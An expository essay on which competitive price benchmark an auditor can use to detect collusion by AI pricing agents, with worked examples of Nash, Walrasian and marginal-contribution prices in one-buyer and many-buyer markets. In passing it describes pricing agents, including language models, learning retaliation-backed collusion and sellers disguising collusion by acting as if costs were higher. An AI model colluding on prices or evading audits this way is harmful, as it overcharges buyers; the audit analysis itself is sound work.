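# Market-clearing price equilibria as a benchmark for detecting collusion by AI pricing agents

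## What must a competitive benchmark for pricing agents do?

A pricing agent is an algorithm or language model that sets a seller's price and adapts it to what it observes. Such agents are common in online retail. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. When several agents set prices in the same market, those prices sometimes settle above the competitive level, and economists and regulators worry that the agents have learned to collude. To check, an auditor needs a competitive benchmark, meaning the price or profit the auditor takes as the outcome of competition. Economic theory offers several candidates, which can differ for the same market.

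Suppose two sellers each offer one product that costs 1.00 per unit to supply, and both sellers' agents charge 1.80 every week. An auditor cannot tell from price and cost alone whether the agents are colluding, because the answer also depends on how readily buyers would switch from one product to the other.

### Prices in a single round

Both sellers use posted prices, meaning that each item has a take-it-or-leave-it price that is the same for every buyer. In each round, the sellers choose their prices at the same time, the buyers respond, and each seller earns its margin on every unit it sells. Prices form a static Nash equilibrium when no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both products would charge to maximize total profit.

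Much of the research on pricing agents uses one simple test market, which Calvano and colleagues made standard. In it, the share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. The number μ measures how different the products are in buyers' eyes. When μ is close to zero, nearly everyone who buys takes the cheaper product. When it is large, many buyers stay with their favourite even if it costs more.

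Calvano and colleagues set the cost at 1 and μ at 0.25. For the same market, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports a static Nash price of about 1.473 and a monopoly price of about 1.925. So 1.80 is well above the Nash price and close to where learning agents tend to end up, which was around 1.78 in that paper's simulations.

Doubling μ to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, raises the static Nash price to 1.80. Each seller has enough loyal buyers that cutting its price would lower its profit, and two agents that ignored each other's future behaviour could settle at exactly this price. The auditor sees the same price and cost in both markets.

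### Why repetition can support higher prices

In the earlier market with μ at 0.25, each seller earns about 0.327 per potential buyer when both charge 1.80, compared with 0.223 at the static Nash price of 1.47. But 1.80 is unstable in a single round, because if one seller keeps that price, the other earns the most, 0.364, by dropping to about 1.61. Both sellers have this incentive to undercut, so in a one-off game the price falls to 1.47.

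Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes a simple rule that can sustain a high price when sellers meet every week. Each seller charges the high price as long as everyone has done so in the past, and returns to the competitive price once anyone has charged less. Under this rule, an undercutter gains 0.037 once and then loses 0.104 in every later round. Undercutting is therefore profitable only for a seller that values next week's profit at roughly a quarter of this week's, or less. A short price war followed by a return to high prices can also deter undercutting, provided that it lowers the undercutter's profit enough and that the sellers would really carry it out. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts how researchers have since looked for the same deterrent effect in language models.

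Repetition therefore makes many prices stable. The folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs as equilibria of a repeated game. Both 1.47 and 1.80 can be equilibria of the repeated game, so an auditor learns little about how the sellers reached a price by knowing that it is an equilibrium. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), the literature instead uses the Nash equilibrium of the single round as its baseline.

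### High prices, understandings and agreements

A supra-competitive price is any price above the competitive benchmark, even if coordination did not cause it. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby a government to impose a price floor. Software can also go wrong. In *Price Competition in Online Combinatorial Markets*, Babaioff, Nisan and Paes Leme (2014) recall a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, that one Amazon seller offered for 23.6 million dollars and another for 18.6 million. One seller kept setting its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the other used 1.27 times the first's, and neither rule took account of what a buyer might pay. Each pair of updates raised both prices by more than a quarter.

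High prices count as collusion only when they are sustained by strategies that make undercutting unprofitable, with or without an agreement. Economists call the collusion tacit when sellers arrive at such strategies without arranging them, because each correctly expects a price cut to bring retaliation. An agreement is a separate fact about how the sellers reached that understanding, and American law prohibits the agreement. Sellers can also have an agreement without high prices, as when cartel members promise to raise prices and then break the promise.

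With pricing agents, the difference between a high price and collusion matters in practice. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports simulations in which learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36% of cases. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that the standard experiments show any punishment mechanism. Even a good benchmark can show only that a price of 1.80 is too high for competition, and the auditor still has to find out why.

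### What an item adds for a buyer

The test market represents buyers' preferences with a single number, μ. The relevant theory of price equilibria instead represents each buyer's preferences with a valuation, a function v that gives what each set of items is worth to that buyer. For example, a company that wants map data might have a choice of two vendors' feeds. Feed A alone is worth 10 to the company and feed B alone is worth 8. Because the feeds cover much of the same ground, together they are worth 13 rather than 18.

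This valuation is submodular: an item adds less value the more items the buyer already has. Feed A adds 10 to a company with no data but only 5 to one that already has feed B. Formally, for any set S contained in a larger set T, and any item x outside both,

v(S with x) − v(S) ≥ v(T with x) − v(T).

The marginal contribution of a seller's item is the value the buyer would lose if the item were removed from the full set N, or v(N) − v(N without i). It is 13 − 8 = 5 for feed A and 13 − 10 = 3 for feed B. These are the competitive prices when supply is free, and the same rule holds for any single buyer with a submodular valuation, as long as the contributions are positive.

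### Three meanings of "competitive"

The oldest benchmark is price equal to cost. It comes from the model of Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products undercut each other until no margin remains. This result also requires the sellers to have equal costs. Bichler and colleagues note that if one seller's unit cost is 1.00 and its only rival's is 1.50, the lower-cost seller will typically charge 1.50 or just below. Its margin is then nearly 50% over cost, even though the two sellers are competing fiercely.

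Walrasian prices are those at which price-taking buyers' demand matches supply, even if a seller could gain by changing its price. Suppose each map vendor has one copy to sell and no costs. If the company takes the larger set whenever it is indifferent, it will buy both feeds at any prices up to 5 for A and 3 for B. Prices of 2 for A and 1 for B therefore clear the market, as do prices of 0 for both.

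Only one of those pairs is a static Nash equilibrium. At prices of 2 and 1, vendor A could raise its price to 5 and still make the sale, and vendor B could raise its price to 3. At 5 and 3, neither can go higher without losing the customer. So in this market, pricing at cost gives 0 for each feed, the Walrasian prices fill a rectangle, and the static Nash prices are its upper corner. In their proof of the general case, Babaioff and colleagues likewise first collect all the prices at which the buyer takes everything, then show that the equilibria in which the buyer does so are the points where no price can rise further.

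Borodin and Rakheja (2019), in *Electronic markets with multiple submodular buyers*, remark in passing that Walrasian prices are a market-clearing Nash equilibrium. That description is too loose for an auditor. A market-clearing equilibrium is a static Nash equilibrium in prices at which every copy of every item is sold. Prices of 2 and 1 for the map data sell every copy but are not a Nash equilibrium.

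Static Nash prices are the natural choice of the three for detecting collusion. Harrington defines competitive prices as those that would prevail if firms did not coordinate, and adds that they can exceed cost because a firm may have some market power of its own. If the benchmark were price equal to cost, prices raised by that market power alone would count as collusive. Walrasian prices assume that sellers ignore their own influence on the price, which is an odd requirement for software meant to maximise profit.

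### What a usable benchmark needs

An auditor who adopts static Nash prices still has to be able to use them. Five things are necessary:

1. The benchmark exists in the market under audit.
2. It is unique, or at least narrowly bounded.
3. The auditor can compute it from data within reach.
4. Competing agents reach it.
5. Colluding agents do not.

The equilibrium that a benchmark relies on may not exist. Babaioff and colleagues prove that one always exists when there is a single buyer whose valuation the sellers know, but they also show that when several buyers face the same posted prices, there may be no equilibrium, not even an approximate one. They suggest that this may explain the price cycles observed among online retailers. In such a market, the auditor may have no single competitive price to look up.

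Whether equilibrium prices are unique depends on what buyers want. If each feed in the map example were instead useless without the other, and the pair were worth 10, prices of 9 and 1 would be a static Nash equilibrium, as would 5 and 5, or 1 and 9. An auditor who found the first vendor charging 9 would have no grounds for calling that price too high. Submodular valuations exclude this kind of dependence between items, which is a large part of their appeal for a benchmark.

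Data may be the hardest of the five requirements to meet in practice, because sellers know their costs and the auditor usually does not. In the test market with μ at 0.25, the static Nash price would be 1.80 if both sellers' costs were 1.38 instead of 1.00. Sellers colluding at 1.80 could therefore look competitive by behaving as though their costs were 38% higher. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, acknowledge that sellers could look competitive this way or by ignoring market information that would have led to lower prices.

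Whether competing agents reach the static Nash price depends on how they learn. Some families of learning algorithm provably reach it, while others end up at higher prices by mistake or by learning to retaliate, according to Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) call Nash equilibrium the "usual gold standard" for competitive outcomes, but for a broad class of learning algorithms they construct games in which the average of play does not converge to any Nash equilibrium. These are worst cases, and convergence may well be easier in real pricing games. Still, it would be unfair to hold sellers to a price that non-collusive software cannot find.

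The last requirement is that the benchmark differ from what colluders would do, as it does for the map vendors. When they compete, they collect 5 + 3 = 8. If they acted as one and kept to separate posted prices, they would earn more by withdrawing feed B and selling feed A for 10. The auditor would then see feed A priced at twice its benchmark and feed B unsold. If the feeds did not overlap and were worth 18 together, competition would already give prices of 10 and 8, and collusion could add nothing. No test could then distinguish collusion from competition by price, though buyers would lose nothing from the collusion.

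An audit can raise a false alarm by flagging sellers who are not colluding, or commit a miss by passing sellers who are. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses the similar terms false positive and false negative but defines them by price, so that a false negative is any algorithm that enables supra-competitive prices and still passes. The two sets of definitions give different results for an agent that is stuck at a price of 1.80 because it learned badly. Flagging that agent is a false alarm if the audit is meant to detect collusion, but a success if it is meant to keep prices down.

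In the two-seller case, an auditor who uses cost as the benchmark will flag a pair charging 1.47, which is a false alarm if μ is 0.25. An auditor who wrongly believes that μ is 0.5 will clear a colluding pair charging 1.80. An auditor who knows μ but is unsure of the cost, and allows a margin for error by flagging only prices above 1.85, will accuse fewer innocent sellers but will also miss the colluding pair.

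## What price does competition give when one buyer faces many sellers?

The static Nash price is easiest to work out when there is one buyer and every seller knows what each set of items is worth to that buyer. Babaioff and colleagues studied this case with online markets in mind, such as a cloud customer buying storage, databases and bandwidth from different vendors, or an advertiser buying data about the same users from several agencies. They prove that when the buyer's valuation is submodular, each seller earns exactly its marginal contribution, which is the rule behind the map vendors' prices of 5 and 3.

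The game has n sellers. Each owns one item, has no costs and posts one price. The buyer looks at all the prices and buys the set S that leaves the most value after paying, meaning the set with the largest

v(S) − p(S)

where p(S) is the total price of the items in S. A seller whose item is in that set earns its price, and the others earn nothing. The valuation is zero for the empty set, and an extra item never makes the buyer worse off. Only the sellers behave strategically, since the buyer does not haggle or pretend to want less. Most of the results concern pure equilibria, in which each seller settles on one price instead of drawing it at random.

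### Perfect substitutes and perfect complements

Two much older models are special cases of this game. One is Bertrand competition, which arises when the buyer values any one item at 10 and further items at nothing. Because the sellers have no costs, the price falls to zero.

At the other extreme, the full set of items is worth 10 to the buyer, and anything less is worth nothing. Babaioff and colleagues identify this case with Nash bargaining, John Nash's model of how two parties divide a gain. As with two map feeds that are useless apart, any prices that add up to 10 are an equilibrium. There are also equilibria in which nothing sells. If two sellers each ask for 10, the buyer buys nothing, and neither seller can make a sale by cutting its own price because the other's price equals the value of the whole set. The theory therefore does not even determine whether the sellers would trade.

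With perfect substitutes, each item's marginal contribution is zero, which is also its equilibrium price. With perfect complements, each item's marginal contribution is 10, but the sellers cannot all charge that much.

### An example with three sellers

Suppose an advertiser can buy files of user data from three agencies. File 1 alone is worth 10, file 2 is worth 8 and file 3 is worth 6. The files overlap, so files 1 and 2 together are worth 14, files 1 and 3 are worth 13, and files 2 and 3 are worth 11. All three together are worth 16.

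File 1 adds 10 for an advertiser with no data, 6 for one that already has file 2, 7 for one that has file 3, and only 5 for one that has both. The other two files also add less as the advertiser's collection grows, so the valuation is submodular. The marginal contributions are

- 16 − 11 = 5 for file 1
- 16 − 13 = 3 for file 2
- 16 − 14 = 2 for file 3

and these are the only equilibrium prices. The advertiser pays 10 for data worth 16 and keeps 6.

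| Files bought | Value | Total price | Left for the advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The advertiser would do just as well by leaving out any one of the files. If agency 1 raised its price to 5.10, the advertiser would keep only 5.90 after buying everything, so it would buy just files 2 and 3 and keep 6. If agency 1 cut its price to 4.90, it would still sell its file but earn 0.10 less.

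These prices depend on who else is selling. Without agency 3, file 1 would cost 14 − 8 = 6 and file 2 would cost 14 − 10 = 4. With no rivals, agency 1 could charge 10. An auditor who overlooked agency 3 would set the benchmark for file 1 at 6 and accept a price that is 20% too high.

### Why no other prices are stable

Here mᵢ is the marginal contribution of item i and pᵢ is its price. The proof is short when every marginal contribution is positive, as in the example.

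A seller that charges less than mᵢ always makes a sale, because submodularity guarantees that item i adds at least mᵢ to the buyer's value, whatever else the buyer takes. A seller earning less than mᵢ could therefore earn more by charging just under mᵢ. So in equilibrium, every seller makes a sale and charges at least mᵢ.

The buyer therefore takes the full set N. Leaving out item i would lose the buyer mᵢ in value and save pᵢ. Since the buyer keeps the item, pᵢ cannot be more than mᵢ, and the price must be exactly mᵢ.

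Items with a marginal contribution of zero make the proof harder because they may go unsold. Suppose two identical files are worth 10 each, and the buyer takes only one. Without that file, the buyer would lose 10 in value, yet its equilibrium price is zero. The unsold copy keeps the price down, which an auditor who valued only the sold items would miss. Babaioff and colleagues complete the proof by showing that unsold items always keep prices down in this way. They treat two cases separately, but a single argument covers both. Let S be the set that the buyer purchases.

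1. An unsold item adds nothing to S. If it did, its seller could charge half of what it adds and make a sale. By submodularity, the unsold items together add nothing either, so v(S) = v(N).
2. Take any item i in S. Its seller cannot raise the price even slightly without losing the sale, or it would do so. There must therefore be another set, T, that does not contain item i and leaves the buyer exactly as well off as S.
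3. Any item that is in T but not in S has a price of zero. Otherwise its seller could halve the price, which would make T better than S and win a sale. Similarly, an item in neither set adds nothing to T, because its seller could otherwise charge a little and sell it alongside T.
4. Now combine S and T and leave out item i. This combination costs p(S) − pᵢ, since the extra items from T are free. It is worth v(N without i), since the items still missing add nothing. The buyer chose S instead, so

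v(N) − p(S) ≥ v(N without i) − p(S) + pᵢ

and therefore pᵢ ≤ v(N) − v(N without i) = mᵢ.

So each seller earns its marginal contribution in every pure equilibrium, which also determines its price if the contribution is positive. A seller with a contribution of zero earns nothing, but it may post any price at which the buyer doesn't buy its item. With three identical files, for example, two sellers might charge zero while the third charges a million. The auditor should therefore ignore the posted prices of items that do not sell.

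Competition wastes nothing in this market, because v(S) = v(N) means that the buyer always ends up with the full value on offer.

### What happens when the buyer is indifferent

Four of the bundles in the table leave the advertiser with 6. For prices of 5, 3 and 2 to be an equilibrium, the advertiser has to break this tie by taking all three files. Borodin and Rakheja assume that buyers always choose the larger set in a tie, and prove that an item then sells whenever its price is no higher than its marginal contribution. Adding such an item to any set leaves the buyer at least as well off, so the buyer never chooses a set without it.

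An exact equilibrium may not exist under a different tie-breaking rule. Babaioff and colleagues give the example of a single seller and a buyer who values the item at 1 but won't buy it at exactly that price. The seller could earn more by raising any price below 1 closer to 1, but it sells nothing at 1.

This is a small problem in practice. Babaioff and colleagues prove that, however the buyer breaks ties, there are prices arbitrarily close to the equilibrium at which no seller could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its price. They find these prices by lowering each equilibrium price slightly. At 4.99, 2.99 and 1.99, for instance, the advertiser strictly prefers to buy all three files. An auditor comparing prices with the benchmark only needs to allow for a difference of about a cent.

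### The range of prices that clear the market

An auditor might hope to skip the sellers' incentives and look only for prices at which everything sells. For any valuation, the buyer is willing to take the full set exactly when no group of items costs more than it adds. That is, for every group T,

p(T) ≤ v(N) − v(N without T).

When the valuation is submodular, it is enough to check the items one by one. Imagine taking the items in T away from the buyer one at a time. Each loss costs the buyer at least that item's marginal contribution, because fewer items remain to make up for it. The whole group is therefore worth at least the sum of its marginal contributions, and if no single item is overpriced, no group can be. With ties going to the larger set, all items sell exactly when

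0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ mᵢ for every item i.

In the example, the market clears at any price up to 5 for file 1, up to 3 for file 2 and up to 2 for file 3. Depending on these prices, the advertiser could keep anything from 6 to 16.

These are the Walrasian prices of the one-buyer market. *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (Paes Leme and Wong, 2015) notes that such prices exist for a single buyer whatever the valuation. Prices of zero, for instance, always work. *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes* (Gul and Stacchetti, 1999) had already characterized the highest and lowest prices for markets with any number of buyers, under a condition somewhat stronger than submodularity. An item's highest Walrasian price is the total value buyers would lose if the item disappeared, and its lowest is the value they would gain from a second copy. A lone advertiser has no use for a second copy of the same file, so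 the lowest price is zero and the highest is the marginal contribution.

Gul and Stacchetti also proved that Walrasian prices form a lattice. If an auditor takes the higher price for each item from two lists of clearing prices, the resulting list also clears the market. One clearing list therefore has the highest clearing price for every item. Perfect complements have no such list. If a pair of items is worth 10, prices of 9 and 1 clear the market, and so do 1 and 9, but 9 and 9 do not.

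As with the map vendors, the sellers' incentives pick out the top corner, which here is 5, 3 and 2.

This matters if the auditor computes the benchmark with standard methods. Paes Leme's *Gross Substitutability* describes a classic procedure that gives all the items to one buyer at prices of zero and raises an item's price only when another buyer claims it. With a single buyer, no one else claims anything, so the procedure stops immediately with every price at zero. An auditor who used those prices as the benchmark would flag all three agencies for charging ordinary equilibrium prices.

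### Overlapping items without a unique price

It is not enough for items to be substitutes in a loose sense. Babaioff and colleagues show this with three sellers and a buyer who values any one item at 2, any two at 2, and all three at 3. This valuation is subadditive, meaning that a set is never worth more than the total value of its parts. But it is not submodular, because the third item adds more value than the second, which adds none.

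Each item's marginal contribution is 1, but the sellers cannot all charge 1. The buyer would drop two of the items, saving 2 and losing only 1 in value. For everything to sell, any two prices must add up to no more than 1. The equilibria in which everything sells therefore have the form

(x, x, 1 − x), with x between 0 and ½,

or the same prices with the sellers in a different order. Prices of 0, 0 and 1 are an equilibrium, and so are three prices of ½. An auditor who saw one seller charging 1 while the others gave their items away might suspect that something was wrong, but no seller could gain by changing its price alone. Marginal contributions still set an upper limit on prices here, but they no longer provide a benchmark that all the sellers can meet at once.

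### Gross substitutes and random prices

A pricing agent may choose its prices partly at random, either to experiment or to prevent rivals from predicting them. If random pricing could be an equilibrium, the benchmark would be a distribution of prices instead of a single number. Babaioff and colleagues rule this out for valuations that satisfy gross substitutes, the stronger condition that Gul and Stacchetti used. Under this condition, when some prices rise, the buyer still wants the items it had already chosen if their prices have not changed.

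Every valuation of this kind is submodular, but some submodular valuations fail the condition. Paes Leme recounts an example in which items a and b are worth 1 each, item c is worth 2, and no set is worth more than 2. At prices of 0.50 for a, 0.50 for b and 1 for c, the buyer is content to take a and b. If the price of a rises to 1, the buyer switches to c and drops b as well, even though b still costs 0.50.

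There is a simple way to check the condition for a submodular valuation over three items. For each item, add its value alone to the value of the other two as a pair. The largest of the three sums has to occur at least twice. For the user data, the sums are

- 10 + 11 = 21 for file 1
- 8 + 13 = 21 for file 2
- 6 + 14 = 20 for file 3

so the condition holds. For a, b and c the sums are 3, 3 and 4, and the condition fails. With more items, every choice of three must pass the same check, whatever else the buyer already owns.

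When gross substitutes holds and the buyer breaks ties in a way that respects it, every seller with a positive marginal contribution charges exactly that amount, with certainty, even if random prices are allowed. The other sellers earn nothing on average. Suppose all the sellers happen to charge close to the highest prices they ever use. If some of those prices exceed marginal contributions, the buyer will leave out at least one item. Under gross substitutes, a buyer who rejects an item when its rivals are expensive also rejects it when they are cheap, so its seller almost never sells at that high price and earns nothing on average. A seller with a positive marginal contribution would not accept this, because it could earn nearly that contribution for certain. A further step in the proof shows that the sellers whose items remain in the bundle cannot charge more than their marginal contributions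 either.

Equilibrium randomization cannot explain prices that keep changing in a market like this, but an agent that is still experimenting might. For submodular valuations that fail gross substitutes, Babaioff and colleagues establish a unique outcome only for pure equilibria.

### Ownership, budgets and timing

These results can fail when sellers have production costs or when there is more than one buyer. Even with one buyer and no costs, the auditor needs to know who owns which items. *The Pricing War Continues* (Lev, Oren et al., 2014) allows each vendor to own several items and shows that, in any pure equilibrium, the price of each item sold is still its marginal contribution, now measured against the set that the buyer purchases. A vendor therefore only has to decide which items to offer, and a cartel would face the same decision for its members' items.

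If one agency owned files 1 and 2 in the example, it would earn 5 + 3 = 8 by offering both. If it withdrew file 2, it could charge 13 − 6 = 7 for file 1. That is less than 8, so it would offer both at the old prices. But Lev and colleagues construct a market with two vendors, each with two items, in which some vendor always wants to change its selection, so no pure equilibrium exists. When an equilibrium does exist, the buyer may get much less than the full value, and the worst-case loss grows with the logarithm of the largest number of items that any vendor owns.

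The buyer must also be able to afford the full set. *Equilibria and Learning in Modular Marketplaces* (Bhawalkar, Dean et al., 2025) considers specialized AI modules, such as medical or legal models, that a platform pays to use on a user's behalf. Suppose ten modules cost nothing to run, nine are worth 1 each to the user, and the tenth is worth slightly more. The user's budget is 1, and the platform always picks the most valuable set within the budget, without trying to save money. All ten sellers can then charge 1 in equilibrium. The platform buys the slightly better module, and no other seller can win the sale by cutting its price while the rest keep theirs at 1. The user gets one module, although the budget would have covered all ten at 0.10 each.

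In that market, a price of 1 is no higher than any module's marginal contribution, so comparing the two would reveal nothing unusual. Bhawalkar and colleagues instead have the platform choose modules by ranking them by value per unit of price. Under this rule, if each module's cost is small relative to the budget, every equilibrium gives the user at least about half of the best achievable value.

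The game also assumes that sellers set their prices at the same time, whereas real pricing agents may update on different schedules. *On Competing Sellers with Substitutable Goods* (Babaioff, Grofman and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one of two sellers commits first. The buyer wants only one item, and the two are worth a and b to the buyer. The marginal contribution of the first item is a − b, or zero if b is larger, and its seller earns that amount with a posted price, whether or not it commits in advance. To earn more, the seller has to combine commitment with lotteries, in which the buyer pays for a chance of receiving the item. If a is 10, b is 8 and the buyer has to visit the committed seller first, that seller can earn about 4.29 instead of 2.

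One seller's commitment can also help its rival, even without lotteries. Suppose the seller that commits first has the weaker item, worth 8, and its rival's item is worth 10. If the buyer visits the rival first, the rival can always undercut, so the weaker seller earns nothing whatever price it posts. It therefore loses nothing by posting 8, and the rival can then charge 10, five times its marginal contribution of 2. This outcome would not be stable if the sellers chose their prices at the same time, because the weaker seller could charge 7.99 and take the sale.

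## When does a market-clearing equilibrium exist with costs and several buyers?

Most pricing agents post one price for many customers, and each unit they sell usually costs something to supply. Borodin and Rakheja studied the marginal-contribution rule in such a market. Each of n sellers has its own item, with m copies and a fixed cost per copy. Each of m buyers has a submodular valuation and wants at most one copy of any item. This model fits data files and software licences well. As in the one-buyer market, the sellers know every valuation, and a buyer who is indifferent between two sets takes the larger one. The market now clears when every buyer buys every item.

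### The lowest marginal contribution sets the price

An item's marginal contribution can differ between buyers. Suppose an agency has a file that costs nothing to copy, and the file's marginal contribution is 10 for one advertiser and 6 for another. The agency earns 12 if it sells to both at a price of 6, but only 10 if it sells to one at a price of 10. It therefore charges 6, and the market for the file clears.

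If the first advertiser's figure rises from 10 to 14, the agency can earn 14 by serving that advertiser alone, more than the 12 it would earn from serving both. Both copies sell only at a price of 6 or less, and the agency would abandon any such price, so no market-clearing equilibrium exists.

Borodin and Rakheja prove that a market with any number of sellers and buyers turns on the same comparison. For a given item, let a₁ be the lowest marginal contribution among the buyers, a₂ the next lowest, and so on up to aₘ, and let c be the cost of a copy. A market-clearing equilibrium exists exactly when, for every item, a₁ is at least c and

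(m − j + 1)(aⱼ − c) ≤ m(a₁ − c) for every j from 2 to m.

The left side is the profit from charging aⱼ, a price that m − j + 1 buyers will pay. The right side is the profit from charging a₁ and selling to everyone. When the condition holds, the only market-clearing equilibrium has every item priced at a₁.

The proof runs as follows.

1. If every buyer takes every item, no price can be above a₁, because the buyer with the lowest marginal contribution would leave that item out.
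2. No price can be below a₁ either, because the seller could raise it to a₁ without losing anyone, just as in the one-buyer market.
3. That leaves a₁ as the only candidate for each item. Now let one seller raise its price. The other items are still cheap enough for every buyer to want them all, so each buyer takes the dearer item only if its price is no more than that buyer's marginal contribution. The seller therefore faces a demand curve with steps at a₁, a₂ and so on. It stays at the lowest step only if no higher step pays better, which is the condition above.

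The advertiser in the three-file example had marginal contributions of 5, 3 and 2. Now a second advertiser arrives, for whom the files do not overlap and are worth 3, 4 and 3. The lowest contributions across the two advertisers are 3, 3 and 2. Every seller passes the comparison, so these are the clearing prices. The second advertiser lowers the price of file 1 from 5 to 3, but agency 1 earns 6 instead of 5 by selling to both. An auditor who knew only about the first advertiser would set the benchmark for file 1 two-thirds too high.

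If file 1 were worth only 2 to the newcomer, agency 1 would go back to charging 5 and sell only to the first advertiser. The other two agencies would keep their prices. These prices would still be a static Nash equilibrium, but one copy of file 1 would go unsold.

With many buyers, the condition limits how much they can differ. At most half of them can offer a seller twice the margin that the lowest buyer offers, and at most a tenth can offer ten times as much. Ten buyers with margins of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 are far from meeting the condition. If copies cost nothing, a price of 1 earns the seller 10, while a price of 5 attracts six buyers and earns 30. Most consumer markets probably fail the condition too, because sellers there willingly set prices at which some shoppers buy nothing, as they do in the standard test market.

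The obstacle is the single posted price. If the agents could quote each buyer a separate price, each buyer would effectively be a one-buyer market and would pay its marginal contribution. The advertisers at 14 and 6 would then both get the file.

### What costs change

The clearing price a₁ does not depend on the seller's cost, which only affects whether the seller is willing to charge that price. In the example of advertisers with contributions of 10 and 6, an agency with a cost of c per copy will serve both if 10 − c ≤ 2(6 − c), or c ≤ 2. The equilibrium price therefore stays at 6 as the cost rises from 0 to 2, then jumps to 10 once the cost exceeds 2.

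Sellers who exaggerate their costs a little usually cannot shift the benchmark, which is an improvement on the test market, where any increase in cost raises the static Nash price. But if an auditor knows only that the cost is between 1.50 and 2.50, the competitive price could be 6 or 10.

With a single buyer, the condition reduces to a₁ ≥ c, so all items sell at their marginal contributions as long as each contribution covers the item's cost. Suppose instead that agency 3 in the original three-file market has to pay 2.50 per copy. Its file adds only 2 to the other two, so it cannot sell alongside them at a profit. It can still offer the file at 2.50 as a replacement for one of them. The equilibrium prices are then 5.50 for file 1 and 3.50 for file 2, the most each agency can charge before the advertiser would switch to file 3. Both prices are 0.50 higher than when agency 3 had no costs.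 To calculate them, the auditor needs to know the cost of agency 3, which sells nothing, but not the costs of the other two agencies.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists, at least approximately, for one buyer with any valuation, if the buyer breaks ties consistently. Ties can rule out an exact equilibrium, as in the market without costs. The buyer buys the set it would have chosen if every seller had charged its own cost.

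Costs can also allow more than one equilibrium. Suppose the earlier buyer, who values items a and b at 1 each, item c at 2 and no set at more than 2, faces sellers whose costs are 0.10 each for a and b and 0.30 for c. The buyer can get everything it wants from c alone, so the sellers of a and b can charge at most 0.30 between them. Babaioff and colleagues list as equilibria all prices for a and b that are at least 0.10 each and total 0.30 or less, with c at 0.30. But if the total is below 0.30, the prices are not an equilibrium, because either seller could raise its price and still make the sale. When the total is exactly 0.30, neither can, so a at 0.10 and b at 0.20 is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. The buyer sees a and b as substitutes, but their sellers need each other to compete with c, so they divide 0.30 much as sellers of perfect complements would. An auditor could therefore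 check the total of the two prices but not either price on its own.

An equilibrium can also be wasteful. In a small version of another example by Babaioff and colleagues, a customer wants nine units of storage and values each at 1. Two large providers each offer all nine units as a package that costs them 8 to supply, and nine small providers can each supply one unit at no cost. If the large providers charge 8 and the small ones charge 1, the customer buys a package and gets a surplus of 1. No small provider can win the customer by cutting its price, since even a free unit would leave the customer no better off. The package sells at cost, but supplying it costs 8 when the small providers could together have supplied the same nine units at no cost. Babaioff and colleagues show that this cannot happen under gross substitutes, where every equilibrium maximizes total value minus cost.

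### Equilibria that do not clear the market

A seller may have other equilibrium prices even when the clearing condition holds. In the simplest case, the seller earns the same profit at two prices. For example, if a file with no costs is worth 12 to one advertiser and 6 to another, the agency earns 12 whether it sells to one advertiser at 12 or to both at 6, so both prices are equilibria.

Borodin and Rakheja claim that this can happen without a tie when more than one buyer is submodular. Their example has three items at prices of 10, 10 and 20, but these prices are not an equilibrium with the values in their table. Seller 1 sells one copy at 10, but could earn 11 by cutting its price to 5.50 and winning the second buyer too.

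The claim is nonetheless correct, as a larger market shows. It has six items, two buyers and no costs. Buyer 1 values items 1, 2 and 3 at 100 each. It values items 4, 5 and 6 at 48 each, but at only 38 each if it also has all of items 1, 2 and 3. Buyer 2 has the same tastes with the two groups swapped. In the full set, each item has a marginal contribution of 70 for the buyer who likes it more and 38 for the other. Since 70 is less than twice 38, the clearing condition holds strictly, and pricing every item at 38 is an equilibrium in which each seller earns 76.

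It is also an equilibrium for all six sellers to charge 100. Each buyer takes its three favourites, and each seller earns 100. To win the second buyer as well, a seller would have to cut its price to 48 or less, and would then earn at most 96.

Here, each seller's high price helps the others charge high prices too, without any coordination. When all prices are high, buyers own fewer items, so each item is worth more to them. A seller that could get only 70 from the buyer willing to pay the most in the low-price equilibrium can get 100 in the high-price one. An auditor who used the clearing price of 38 as the benchmark would find six sellers charging more than two and a half times as much, even though none of them were colluding.

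Borodin and Rakheja rule this out when at most one buyer has a valuation that is not additive. A buyer is additive if each item is worth the same to it whatever else it owns. They also require that each seller strictly prefers serving everyone to serving only the keener buyers, and that a₁ is strictly above cost. The clearing equilibrium is then the only pure equilibrium. An additive buyer's demand for an item does not depend on what other sellers charge, so a seller that failed to sell to the non-additive submodular buyer would be relying on additive buyers alone and could earn more by lowering its price to a₁ and serving everyone. The submodular buyer therefore buys every item, and the effect that kept prices at 100 cannot arise.

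This condition is easy to state but hard to meet, since it asks that overlap between products matter to only one customer.

There is at least a limit on how much value can go to waste. With no costs, Borodin and Rakheja prove that in any pure equilibrium the buyers' purchases are worth at least 1/Hₘ of what the full sets would be worth to them, where

Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

This guarantees two-thirds for two buyers and about 19% for a hundred. In the six-item market, the expensive equilibrium delivers 600 of a possible 828, or 72%.

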